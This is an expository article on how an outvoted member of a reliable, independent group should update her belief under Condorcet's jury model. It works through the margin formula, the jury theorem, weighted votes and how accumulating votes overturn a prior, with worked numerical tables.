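# When a Reliable Majority Disagrees: Rational Dissent under Condorcet's Assumptions

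## The outvoted member and the standard jury model

Rational dissent under Condorcet's assumptions is a topic in epistemology and democratic theory. It concerns a person who judges a yes-or-no question, learns that most of a group of reliable, independent judges answered the other way, and must decide how much weight to give their disagreement. The assumptions come from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and philosopher who applied probability theory to majority decisions.

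A juror in a court that decides by simple majority considers the evidence and votes "innocent", but the jury votes seven to five for guilt. She has heard no new arguments or evidence since voting, and she finds no mistake in her reasoning. She has learned only that seven of the other eleven jurors, whom she considers about as reliable as herself, disagree with her. What should she now believe about the defendant?

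If votes only record what people want, the count gives an outvoted juror no reason to believe anything new about the defendant. *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron et al., 1989) describes a received view of democracy on which ballots express preferences and a good procedure pleases as many people as fairness allows. It contrasts this with an epistemic conception, on which a vote is a judgment that can be true or false. A juror's ballot is plainly a judgment, so the other jurors' ballots are evidence, and the outvoted juror's question is how to weigh them.

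### Bayes' rule in odds form

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The juror's prior is her credence before she takes in a piece of evidence, and her posterior is her credence afterwards. Both terms are relative to that evidence, so her credence at the end of the trial is her posterior with respect to the testimony and her prior with respect to the ballot count.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial. A credence of 75% in guilt is odds of 3 to 1. Write $G$ for "the defendant is guilty" and $E$ for the evidence. Bayes' rule is then

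$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(\text{not }G\mid E)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid \text{not }G)}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, and the first factor on the right is the prior odds. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent.

Suppose someone starts with a credence of 30% in guilt, which is odds of 3 to 7. She then learns that one juror, who has a 70% chance of voting correctly whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, voted "guilty". That vote had probability 0.7 if the defendant is guilty and 0.3 if he is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 7/3. Her new odds are 3/7 × 7/3 = 1, and her credence rises to 50%. A second person who began at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, moves to 21 to 1 on the same news, or about 95%. Their credences still differ widely, but the vote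 multiplied each person's odds by 7/3. Because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on prior beliefs, List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, uses it to measure the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis.

So the juror needs a likelihood ratio for a 7 to 5 split, which requires a model of how jurors arrive at their votes.

### The standard jury model

The usual model, which List calls the classical Condorcet jury model, has these assumptions:

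- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is correct.
- Every judge has the same chance $p$ of giving the correct answer, and $p$ is above one half. This chance is the judge's competence.
- Competence is symmetrical: $p$ is the same whichever answer happens to be true. A juror is as good at recognising innocence as at recognising guilt.
- The judgments are independent given the truth. Once the right answer is fixed, one judge's vote gives no further clue to another's.

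The assumption that there is a correct answer is the most philosophical of the four. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Dietrich and Spiekermann allow that judgments of taste may have no correct answer, and that the existence and nature of moral facts is controversial. But the model does not require full moral realism, only a standard of correctness that does not depend on who votes or how. They think vagueness about the question is the more common problem in politics. In a presidential election, for example, some voters may take the question to be who would best serve the public good, and others who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Criminal guilt fits the assumption easily, since whether the defendant committed the crime was settled before the jury met.

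The last assumption needs the words "given the truth" because the votes are not independent without them. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start and $p$ is 0.7. Before any ballot is opened, the chance that a particular juror has voted "guilty" is 50%. After one colleague's ballot is found to say "guilty", that chance rises to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because guilt is now more likely. Without this link through the truth, the votes would carry no information about the defendant. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2016) adds a subtler reason for the wording. Where guilt is easier to detect than innocence, learning that one juror was right makes guilt more probable, and so makes it more probable that the others were right too. Holding the truth fixed removes that correlation, but not correlations from other sources, such as a lying witness who fools everybody,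 which cause problems for the model later on.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Let $n$ be an odd number of judges, so that ties cannot arise. The chance that more than half of them answer correctly, the group's majority reliability, is the sum of the binomial probabilities of every winning total $h$:

$$P_n=\sum_{h>n/2}\binom{n}{h}p^h(1-p)^{n-h}.$$

Condorcet's jury theorem states that, in the standard model with $1/2 < p < 1$, $P_n$ rises with every two judges added and tends to 1 as $n$ grows without limit. The theorem comes from Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785, a treatise on the probability that majority decisions are correct. Laplace and Poisson took up his ideas, but the work was then forgotten until 1958, when, according to Grofman, Owen and Feld's *13 theorems in search of truth*, Duncan Black rediscovered it.

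For the rise with group size, Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short argument. Two newcomers can change the result only if the existing group is within a single vote of a tie. If the wrong answer leads by one, two correct newcomers rescue the group; if the right answer leads by one, two mistaken newcomers sink it. Competent newcomers are more often both right than both wrong. Competent groups, on the other hand, are more often one vote to the good than one vote to the bad, which gives the newcomers more chances to do harm. The two effects pull in opposite directions, and the sum comes out in favour of the larger group. Writing $n=2k+1$, the gain is

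$$P_{n+2}-P_n=\binom{n}{k}p^{k+1}(1-p)^{k+1}(2p-1),$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds one half.

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. Judges in this model behave like tosses of one coin with a bias $p$ towards the truth, so in a large group the share of correct votes settles close to $p$. If $p$ is 0.51, the share settles near 51%, and any share above 50% is a correct majority. The share varies less in larger groups. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about five percentage points for 101 judges but only half a point for 10,001. The one-point gap between 51% and 50% is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation in the small group and two standard deviations in the large one.

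By the same reasoning, if $p$ is 0.49, the share of correct votes settles just below one half as the group grows. The majority becomes steadily more likely to be wrong, and in a large enough group it is almost certain to be wrong. If $p$ is exactly one half, the majority is as likely to be right as wrong, whatever the size of the group.

The binomial formula gives these chances that the majority is right:

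| Competence $p$ | 11 judges | 101 judges | 1,001 judges | 10,001 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 47.3% | 42.0% | 26.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.51 | 52.7% | 58.0% | 73.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.55 | 63.3% | 84.4% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 0.60 | 75.3% | 97.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.70 | 92.2% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If eleven judges are each barely better than chance, their majority is also barely better than chance. Under Condorcet's theorem, majorities are highly reliable when the group is large or its members are reasonably competent. A jury is small, so its reliability depends on its members' competence.

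### This majority, given this tally

The juror would be mistaken to adopt the figure for her jury's size in such a table as her credence that the majority is right. Majority reliability is the probability, before the vote, that a majority will find the truth, given what the truth is. The juror has seen the vote and does not know the truth, so she wants the probability that the defendant is guilty given that seven jurors said so and five did not. List describes this as a contrast between a "global" perspective, suited to someone choosing a voting procedure, and the "local" perspective of a court or a doctor with particular results to interpret.

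Majority reliability is an average of such posteriors over all possible tallies, and the posterior for a particular tally can be far from that average. With 1,001 judges, $p$ at 0.51 and both answers equally likely at the start, the majority has a 73.7% chance of being right before the vote. If the count is 501 to 500, the winning answer is only 51% likely to be true, because opposing votes cancel and only the margin matters in this model. If the count is 551 to 450, it is 98% likely. The prior also matters, so someone who began with a credence of 10% in the winning answer should put it at about 86% after the 551 to 450 count.

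The two probabilities coincide in one special case, which may be why they are easy to confuse. List shows that if $n$ is odd, the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and one learns only which side won, then the probability that the winning answer is true equals the majority reliability. If a clerk announced only that the majority had voted guilty, his listeners should put the probability of guilt at 73.7%, but that figure would no longer apply once he announced the count.

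*Ask the audience or Condorcet goes to Washington* (Bertram 2004), a blog post about that year's American presidential election, shows this confusion. It quotes as the jury theorem a formula that requires the sizes of the majority and the minority, which are known only after the vote. The post correctly concludes that 100 million voters, each right 50.1% of the time, would almost certainly choose correctly, but that result comes from the binomial sum. The quoted formula gives the probability that a majority is right given how the votes split.

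Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, put the chance that a majority of 51%-competent voters will be right at about 69% for 1,000 voters and 99.97% for 10,000. They take these figures from a 1964 paper by Brian Barry, who drew on Black. The binomial distribution gives about 73% and 98%, so a majority of the larger electorate would err about once in forty votes, not once in three thousand. The published figures are the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives after vote counts of exactly 510 to 490 and 5,100 to 4,900, if both answers were equally likely beforehand. The correction doesn't affect Goodin and Estlund's general point that, as the electorate grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if voters' competence is above one half and almost certain to be wrong if it is below.

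### Belief, vote and compliance

Even if updating by Bayes' rule makes the juror think guilt more likely than not, that doesn't settle what she should do. She might change her credence, change her vote if there is another ballot, or go along with the verdict, and she can do any one of these without the others.

Bayes' rule directly constrains only the outvoted member's credence. In forming that credence, she can defer, adopting the majority's answer because the majority holds it, or she can remain in persistent dissent, still thinking the minority answer more likely than not after weighing the count. In *The Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, Goodin (2002) starts with credence, arguing that no opposition should remain once voters revise their views as Bayesian rationality requires.

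How the outvoted member should vote depends on what a vote is for. Criminal courts ask for proof beyond reasonable doubt, which List models as a credence threshold close to 1, such as 0.95. A juror whose credence in guilt has risen from 30% to 70% now thinks the defendant is probably guilty, but under that rule she should still vote to acquit. The standard jury model instead treats a vote as the voter's answer to the factual question, and the opening case reads her "innocent" that way. A juror can also vote against her belief for strategic reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a nine-member jury in which one juror believes the defendant guilty but reflects that her vote matters only if the other eight split evenly. In that case four competent people would think him innocent, which makes guilt less certain than she supposed, so she votes to acquit.

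The juror may sign the verdict because she accepted majority rule before the trial began, whatever she thinks of this result. In *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Landemore discusses a group whose members have agreed to majority rule in this way, and she grants that a minority that embraced the rule cannot blame others when it leads them wrong. But she thinks the better reason to accept a particular decision is that it is more likely to be accurate than the minority's prediction. That reason depends on belief, so the juror has it only if the count has changed her mind. Her prior agreement gives her a reason to comply even if she is still as sure of the defendant's innocence as when she voted.

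## How far a tally should move an outvoted member

Whether the juror who voted "innocent" can reasonably stay that sure depends on the likelihood ratio of a 7 to 5 split for guilt, which we can calculate using only the standard jury model.

### Condorcet's margin formula

Suppose that $h$ of $n$ jurors vote "guilty" and the other $k$ vote "innocent". If the defendant is guilty, each "guilty" vote is correct and has probability $p$, and each "innocent" vote is a mistake and has probability $1-p$. The votes are independent given the truth, so these probabilities multiply. The chance that seven particular jurors vote "guilty" while the other five vote "innocent" is therefore $p^7(1-p)^5$. Any other choice of seven jurors gives the same count, so the chance of the count itself is that product times the number of ways to choose $h$ jurors from $n$. If the defendant is innocent, the "guilty" votes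 are the mistakes, and $p$ and $1-p$ change places:

$$P(\text{tally}\mid G)=\binom{n}{h}p^{h}(1-p)^{k},\qquad P(\text{tally}\mid \text{not }G)=\binom{n}{h}(1-p)^{h}p^{k}.$$

The likelihood ratio is the left expression divided by the right one. The binomial coefficient cancels, leaving $p/(1-p)$ raised to the power $h-k$. That exponent is the margin $m$, so Bayes' rule becomes

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{m}.$$

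Only the margin between the two sides matters, not the size of the group or the percentage on each side. If each juror has a probability $p = 0.6$ of being right, each "guilty" vote multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5 and each "innocent" vote divides them by 1.5, so opposing votes cancel in pairs. A 7 to 5 vote for "guilty" leaves two votes after cancelling, so it should move a listener exactly as far as two jurors who both say "guilty", or a thousand who split 501 to 499.

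Condorcet's own version gives the probability that the majority is right as $p^m/(p^m+(1-p)^m)$, which is correct only if the two answers were equally likely beforehand. List proves the general form, with $r$ as the prior probability of the majority's answer:

$$\frac{r\,p^m}{r\,p^m+(1-r)(1-p)^m}.$$

He illustrates it with a jury of twelve that votes 12 to 0 for guilt and a jury of a thousand that votes 507 to 493. The second verdict is stronger evidence of guilt, although it looks far less impressive, because its margin is 14 votes and the first's is 12. If jurors are right 60% of the time and the prior is even, the probability of guilt is 99.2% after the first verdict and 99.7% after the second. If the prior is one in a thousand, the probabilities are 11.5% and 22.6%.

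Many people will doubt that the size of the group doesn't matter once the margin is fixed, and they have some reason to. A thousand jurors who are each right 60% of the time should split about 600 to 400, so a split of 507 to 493 is extremely improbable whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. But Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of those two probabilities, which is still 292 to 1. Someone unsure of the jurors' competence might take so even a split as a sign that $p$ is lower than she thought, and for her the size of the group would matter. The standard model rules that out by treating $p$ as known. The result also requires jurors to be as reliable at recognising guilt as innocence. Otherwise, the number of minority votes matters as well as the margin.

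### How large a margin it takes

Solving the formula for $m$ gives the margin that takes someone from a prior $r$ to a chosen credence $c$:

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{c}{1-c}\times\dfrac{1-r}{r}\right)}{\log\left(\dfrac{p}{1-p}\right)}.$$

List works through a case in which jurors are right 60% of the time, the prior probability of guilt is 0.001 and conviction requires a credence of 0.99. The odds must move from 999 to 1 against guilt to 99 to 1 in favour, a factor of 98,901. A margin of 28 votes for guilt multiplies the odds by about 85,000 and a margin of 29 by about 128,000, so the margin must be at least 29. A jury of fewer than 29 could never convict, and a jury of 29 would have to be unanimous. A jury of 600 could convict by 315 to 285, a majority of 52.5%.

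The margins below come from List's table. At a credence of 50% in the majority's answer, an outvoted member no longer thinks her own answer is more likely to be right, and at 99% she is nearly certain of the majority's answer.

| Competence $p$ | Prior 0.1%, to reach 50% | Prior 0.1%, to reach 99% | Prior 25%, to reach 50% | Prior 25%, to reach 99% | Prior 50%, to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
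| 0.51 | 173 | 288 | 28 | 143 | 115 |
| 0.55 | 35 | 58 | 6 | 29 | 23 |
| 0.60 | 18 | 29 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 11 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Someone who gives a claim a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true needs 173 net votes in its favor to think it more likely than not if the judges are right 51% of the time, but only four if they are right 90% of the time. List points out that the judges could equally be repeated medical tests with independent errors. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a condition, and a test for it is right 90% of the time whether or not the patient has it. After three positive results in a row, the probability that the patient has the condition is still only 42%, so a doctor would be right to think the patient probably doesn't have it. A fourth positive raises the probability to 87%.

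The calculation is also an argument against supermajority rules that require a fixed fraction of the votes. A two-thirds rule accepts 8 votes out of 12, a margin of 4, but requires 667 out of 1,000, a margin of 334. List argues that if the aim is to convict whenever guilt is probable enough, the rule should require a fixed margin instead. A fixed fraction can also work worse as the jury grows. If jurors are right 60% of the time, about 60% of a very large jury will vote to convict a guilty defendant, so a two-thirds rule will almost always let him go. List allows that a fixed fraction may have other justifications, such as protecting minorities.

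The philosopher James Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, applies the formula to an electorate. His voter is 95% confident that she has voted for the better of two policies. A thousand people vote, with an average competence of at least 0.55, and 519 of them choose the other policy. She should now be at least 99% confident that the majority is right. Hawthorne's Convincing Majorities Theorem allows voters to differ in competence and uses only their average. It assumes little correlation between their votes and an electorate large enough for the count to follow a bell curve.

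The size of the electorate affects how likely a convincing margin is. Hawthorne's voter needs a margin of about 37. If the other policy is better and voters' average competence is 0.55, an electorate of 570 has an 80% chance of producing a margin that large, and an electorate of 1,158 has a 99% chance. Once she has seen the count, though, the size of the electorate gives her no further evidence.

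### Counting her own vote once

The juror's own ballot is one of the twelve in the tally, and it expresses the judgment that led her to think the defendant innocent. If she starts from what she believed when she voted and then updates on the full tally, she counts that judgment twice.

Suppose that each of the twelve jurors is right 60% of the time and that guilt and innocence were equally likely before anyone judged the case. The outvoted juror's own conclusion, "innocent", lowers her credence in guilt from 50% to 40%. She can then treat the ballots in four ways, two of which are correct.

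| Starting credence in guilt | Votes she adds | Factor | Final credence in guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, before she judged the case | all twelve, 7 to 5 | 1.5² = 2.25 | 69% |
| 40%, after she judged it | the other eleven, 7 to 4 | 1.5³ = 3.375 | 69% |
| 40%, after she judged it | all twelve, 7 to 5 | 2.25 | 60%, with her vote counted twice |
| 50%, before she judged the case | the other eleven, 7 to 4 | 3.375 | 77%, with her vote left out |

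The correct methods agree because Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the evidence arrives in, as Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) remark in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*. It therefore doesn't matter that her own judgment reached her first. She can count it in the prior or in the margin, as long as she does not count it in both.

This kind of mistake matters much less in a large group. Hawthorne's voter is 95% confident when she votes, so that figure already includes her own judgment, and the count of 1,000 seems to include her ballot too. Removing her ballot leaves 519 to 480 and raises her final credence in the majority's policy from 99.1% to 99.2%. For the juror, the same mistake makes a difference of nine percentage points.

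Suppose an outvoted juror has an even prior and no advantage in competence. If she counts her own vote correctly, she should think the majority's answer is the more likely one, because any positive margin gives a factor above 1. In a jury of eleven that votes 6 to 5 for guilt, her credence in guilt should rise from 40% to 60%. The five votes on her side include her own, so the other ten jurors favour guilt by 6 to 4. A tied vote would leave her at 50%.

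Hawthorne expects readers to accept the mathematics and still feel that the answer is wrong. The voter has formed her opinion over a lifetime of experience and has followed the public debate, so she may not see why other people's ballots should unsettle it. He replies that voters looking for the better policy are like climbers finding a route through fog. Each sees a little, and nobody gains by getting his way if it takes the party over a cliff. That is a good reason to want the others' reports, but how much each report is worth still depends on $p$. Her experience already counts through her own judgment. If she wants it to count for more than one vote, she has to claim that she is more reliable than the others on this question, or that she knows something their votes don't reflect.

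### When she is the better judge

Competence differs between people, and the formula adapts easily. Each vote multiplies the odds by its own judge's $p/(1-p)$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the vote of a judge with competence $p_i$ has the weight

$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

and the side with the larger total weight is the likelier to be right if the prior is even. A judge who does no better than a coin has weight zero. One who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so her vote is evidence for the other side.

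Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, prove that weighting members in this way maximises a group's chance of a correct decision if they judge independently and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. In their example, two members of a group of five are right 90% of the time and the other three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than letting one of the two best members decide alone. Weighted voting is right 92.7% of the time. In this group, it follows the two strong members when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

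A judge's weight depends only on her own competence, not on the size or makeup of the group. Whether that weight is enough to carry the decision depends on the other judges. Shapley and Grofman consider three judges with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The best judge outweighs the other two together, so if both disagree with her, her credence that she is right should still be 56%. If the weakest judge improves from 0.55 to 0.65, the same disagreement should lower the best judge's credence to 46%.

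A judge who is right 90% of the time has about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. (Shapley and Grofman print the two weights as 0.9542 and 0.1761 and call them natural logarithms. They are base-ten logarithms, but the ratio is the same in any base.) A 90% judge should therefore keep her own answer against a net five votes from 60% judges, which would leave her 54% confident in it, and yield to a net six, which would leave her 44% confident. On a jury with eleven 60% jurors, she can reasonably persist if she loses 7 to 5 or 8 to 4, since an 8 to 4 loss means the other eleven split 8 to 3, a net five against her. If she loses 9 to 3, she should think the majority is probably right.

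The competence a member needs to justify dissent rises quickly with the margin against her. If the other members are each right 60% of the time and the prior is even, she needs a competence above 69% to hold out against two net votes from them, above 88% against five and above 98% against ten. To hold out against twenty, she would have to be wrong less than once in three thousand questions.

A judge's record offers some check on whether she is that good. Grofman and colleagues report a result by Scott Feld that the more competent a member is, the more often she agrees with the majority verdict. A majority of eleven 60% judges is right about 75% of the time. A 90% judge would agree with it on roughly 70% of questions, so even she would be outvoted on about three in ten. Another 60% judge would agree with it on only 55%. A judge who dissents on nearly half the questions can't easily explain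 it by her superior judgment, at least in a group whose majority is usually right.

When the ballot is secret, she learns the count but not who voted which way, so she can't add up the weights. Grofman and colleagues give a partial substitute. If every judge is right more often than not, a larger majority is always more likely to be correct than a smaller one, even when competence varies. This can fail if the judges are reliable only on average. Their counterexample has two judges who are right 80% of the time and one who is always wrong, an average of 53%. The majority is right two times in three when these judges split two to one, but always wrong when they are unanimous.

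### Learning only that a majority disagreed

Sometimes the outvoted member, like the clerk's listeners, learns only which side won. List calls the exact tally $E$ and the bare fact of a majority $E^*$, and he derives a separate formula for $E^*$, in which the likelihood ratio compares the chances of all the majorities that might have occurred:

$$\frac{P(E^*\mid G)}{P(E^*\mid \text{not }G)}=\frac{\sum_{h>n/2}\binom{n}{h}p^h(1-p)^{n-h}}{\sum_{h>n/2}\binom{n}{h}(1-p)^h p^{n-h}}.$$

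Group size matters to an outvoted member who doesn't know the margin, because the member has to estimate it and larger groups tend to produce larger margins.

The juror knows a little more than an outsider because she knows how she voted. She voted "innocent", so if a majority of the twelve voted "guilty", at least seven of the other eleven did. With $p$ at 0.6, the chance of that is 53.3% if the defendant is guilty and 9.9% if he is innocent, so her credence in guilt should rise from 40% to 78%. Before she learns the count, she should think a 7 to 5 vote about as likely as all the wider splits combined. If she then learns that the vote was 7 to 5, her credence should fall to 69%, and if it was 11 to 1, it should rise to 98%.

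The difference can decide whether she concedes. Suppose the prior probability of guilt was 25% instead of 50%. When she hears that a majority disagreed with her, she should put guilt at 54% and concede that the majority is probably right. If she then learns that the vote was 7 to 5, she should lower her estimate to 43% and return to her original answer. List advises using the exact count whenever it is available, because it contains all the information in the bare announcement and more.

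### Dissent that survives the count

A single inequality covers all these cases. Let $q$ be the outvoted member's own competence, $p$ the competence of each of the others, and $d$ the number of votes by which the others, leaving her out, favour the opposite answer. Having weighed the count, she should still think herself right if

$$\text{her prior odds for her own answer}\times\frac{q}{1-q}\;>\;\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{d}.$$

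If she is only as competent as the others, only her prior can justify her dissent. A lone dissenter among twelve 60% jurors faces $d=11$, and her own judgment cancels one of those eleven votes. She needs prior odds of more than 58 to 1 for her answer, a credence above 98.3%. This prior has to be what she believed before she weighed the case, such as a base rate. The testimony may have left her 99% sure that the defendant is innocent, but her vote already reflects her view of the testimony, so using that 99% as her prior would count the testimony twice.

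A member with an even prior and ordinary competence should give way to any majority, even a narrow one. But when the margin is small, a modest prior advantage for her own answer is enough to justify dissent. If the prior probability of guilt was 35% and each juror is right 60% of the time, a juror who voted "innocent" and lost 6 to 5 should put guilt at 45% and keep her answer. If she lost 7 to 5, she should put it at 55% and switch. Small margins count for even less when the judges are weak: with competence at 0.51, a margin of 2 multiplies the odds by only 1.08, so anyone whose prior credence in her own answer was above 52% can keep it.

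A judge's higher reliability and a prior that favors her answer also combine. With an even prior, a judge who is right 90% of the time should keep her answer against up to a net five votes from judges who are right 60% of the time. If the prior odds favor her answer 3 to 1, she should hold out against up to eight. Even at prior odds of 1,000 to 1, a net twenty-three such votes should change her mind.

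## How accumulating votes overturn a prior opinion

The margin formula shows how a finished tally changes the outvoted member's credence, but not how many judges it takes to produce a margin that changes her mind, or how often such a margin favours the wrong answer. Both questions are easier to answer if the votes arrive one at a time.

Suppose someone holds an opinion with a credence of 99.9%, or odds of 999 to 1. Independent judges, each with competence $p$, then tell her their answers one after another. Her own judgment is already part of the 99.9%, so she counts only their reports. Her log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds on her opinion, start at log 999, or about 6.9. Each report that supports her opinion raises them by the judge's weight, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and each report that contradicts it lowers them by the same amount. When they reach zero, she thinks her opinion is as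 likely to be false as true.

### The average step

If her opinion is in fact false, each judge contradicts it with probability $p$ and supports it with probability $1-p$. On average, then, one report moves her log odds towards the truth by

$$p\log\frac{p}{1-p}-(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}=(2p-1)\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p$ at 0.6, the average step is 0.2 × 0.405, or about 0.081. Dividing 6.9 by 0.081 gives about 85 reports. With $p$ at 0.51, the average step is only 0.0008, so it takes about 8,600 reports.

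| Competence $p$ | Effect of one vote on log odds | Average step towards the truth | Votes that on average cancel odds of 999 to 1 | Margin at which she must concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.040 | 0.0008 | 8,632 | 173 |
| 0.55 | 0.201 | 0.020 | 344 | 35 |
| 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.081 | 85 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 1.099 | 0.549 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 2.197 | 1.758 | 4 | 4 |

Weak judges slow her down because each report carries less evidence and more of the reports cancel out. When the judges' accuracy is close to one half, the weight of each report and the expected majority margin per vote both shrink in proportion to the judges' edge over chance, so the number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of that edge. Judges who are right 50.5% of the time would need about 34,500 votes to cancel the same odds, four times as many as judges who are right 51% of the time.

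The number of votes needed to overturn her opinion grows only with the logarithm of her initial odds. If she had started at 999,999 to 1, odds about a thousand times higher than before, the 60% judges would need about 170 votes instead of 85.

Her log odds reach zero after 85 reports on average, but votes come in whole numbers. In List's table, it takes a margin of 18 to bring her to 50% or below. The tally moves towards the truth by an average of 0.2 votes per report, so it first reaches a lead of 18 after 90 reports on average. Individual runs vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 46 reports.

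### The point of concession

If the judges are right 60% of the time and their votes happen to split in exactly that proportion, her credence changes as follows.

| Votes against and for her opinion | Margin | Her credence in her opinion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 99.9% |
| 15 to 10 | 5 | 99.2% |
| 30 to 20 | 10 | 94.5% |
| 45 to 30 | 15 | 69.5% |
| 51 to 34 | 17 | 50.3% |
| 54 to 36 | 18 | 40.3% |
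| 60 to 40 | 20 | 23.1% |
| 75 to 50 | 25 | 3.8% |
| 90 to 60 | 30 | 0.5% |

At 51 votes to 34 she can still just say that she is probably right, but at 54 to 36 she has to say that she was probably wrong. Every vote shifts the log odds by the same amount, including the votes that take her past that point. When her credence is close to 100%, though, even a large change in the odds moves it only slightly. The first fifty votes cut the odds on her opinion from 999 to 1 to about 17 to 1, but she might think they have hardly affected it, because her credence falls by only about five percentage points. Another fifty like them would lower her credence to 23%.

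Unless the trend reverses, votes after that point make her steadily surer of the new answer. They also bring her into agreement with people who began on the other side. Suppose a second listener started at 999 to 1 against the opinion. At a margin of 40, which takes 200 votes on average, the first listener is 99.99% sure that the opinion is false and the second is surer still. The ratio between their odds is still about a million to one, but it no longer makes any practical difference.

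### When she has to concede

This result holds however strong her opinion is, as long as she is not certain. A credence of exactly 100% means infinite odds, which no finite factor can reduce. If she allows even a one-in-a-billion chance that she is wrong, and she is in fact wrong, about 256 votes from 60% judges will on average bring her odds down to even. List proves that when competence is above one half, the chance that the true answer wins by at least any chosen margin tends to 1 as the group grows. So if she is wrong, a large enough group will almost certainly produce the margin needed to change her mind.

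Having every judge better than chance may not be enough, however, if later judges are ever closer to guessing. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study groups in which each judge has a different known competence and each vote has its proper log-odds weight. They prove that, starting from even odds, the chance of a wrong decision goes to zero only if the total average movement, which is the sum of the judges' average steps, grows without limit. In an endless line of judges, for example, the first might be right 60% of the time, the second 55%, the third 53.3% and so on, with the edge over chance falling as 0.1, 0.1/2, 0.1/3. Their average steps add up to only 0.13, less than two 60% judges would contribute. By Berend and Kontorovich's bound, even the best weighting of these votes would give the wrong answer more than one time in six.

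If every judge is right at least 51% of the time, the steps cannot shrink to nothing. She doesn't need to know the judges' exact competence, because a margin that is convincing when they are right 51% of the time is at least as convincing if they are better than that. But she does need to be sure of the minimum. If all the judges share one competence that she does not know, their majority's accuracy levels off at the probability that this competence exceeds one half, as *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) shows for one family of models.

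The votes must also come from fresh, independent judges. If the twelve jurors who voted 7 to 5 for guilt vote again with nothing new to consider, most will repeat their first answers. Let $c$ be the correlation between a juror's two answers once the truth is fixed. It is 0 if she judges the case entirely afresh and 1 if she repeats her first answer. Hawthorne derives a formula for how much correlation between voters reduces the value of their votes, and the same arithmetic applies to two ballots from one person. The 24 ballots are therefore worth $24/(1+c)$ independent ones.

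If $c$ is 0.9, about one juror in twenty changes her answer, and the 24 ballots are worth about 12.6, so the second round adds less than one vote. With 60% jurors and an even prior, a 7 to 5 split gives a 69.2% probability of guilt. If the same jurors vote again and all keep their answers, the probability rises to 70.1%. If twelve new jurors had split 7 to 5 instead, it would be 83.5%. Repeating the same ballot therefore can't by itself overturn an outvoted member's opinion. Votes from new judges who all rely on one witness have a similar defect.

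### How often the votes mislead

So far we have assumed that her opinion is false. If it is true, a run of mistaken reports can still lead her to abandon it, and we can calculate the chance that this ever happens.

Let $R$ be the chance that the tally ever shows a net lead of one vote for the wrong answer, however long the reports continue. The first report is wrong with probability $1-p$, which produces that lead at once. Otherwise the right answer is one vote ahead, and the tally must first fall back to level and then fall one vote further. Each of these falls has probability $R$, and they are independent, so

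$$R=(1-p)+pR^2.$$

The solutions are 1 and $(1-p)/p$. The chance starts at zero before any reports and grows as more come in, and it cannot pass the smaller solution. If $p$ is above one half, that is $(1-p)/p$, which agrees with the theorem in Lancaster University's *Repeated trials and simple random walks* for a gambler with one pound who bets a pound at a time. For the wrong answer to lead by $m$ votes, the tally must make $m$ such falls, so the chance is

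$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^m.$$

With $p$ at 0.6 and $m$ at 5, the chance that the wrong answer ever leads by five votes in an endless sequence is about 13%. This includes leads that later votes reverse, so it overstates the danger from a vote of fixed size. The chance that eleven 60% judges favour the wrong answer by five or more is 2.9%, and for 101 judges it is below 1%. But 13% is the relevant figure if a chairman can keep calling judges and stop the count whenever it suits him.

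This chance is exactly 1 divided by the likelihood ratio of a margin of $m$, so stronger evidence is proportionally less likely to arise by accident. Someone who holds a true opinion at 999 to 1 would need a misleading margin of 18 to change her mind if the judges are right 60% of the time, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,500. If they are right 51% of the time, she would need a misleading margin of 173, and the chance is about 1 in 1,000. Less reliable judges take far longer to persuade her, but they are hardly more likely ever to persuade her of something false.

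An opinion held at modest odds is much easier to overturn. A juror who is right 60% of the time, starts from an even prior, and reaches the right answer has 60% credence in it. Two net votes against her are enough to make her think she is probably wrong, and there is a 44% chance that she will see them at some point. If more votes follow, they will usually bring her back to the right answer.

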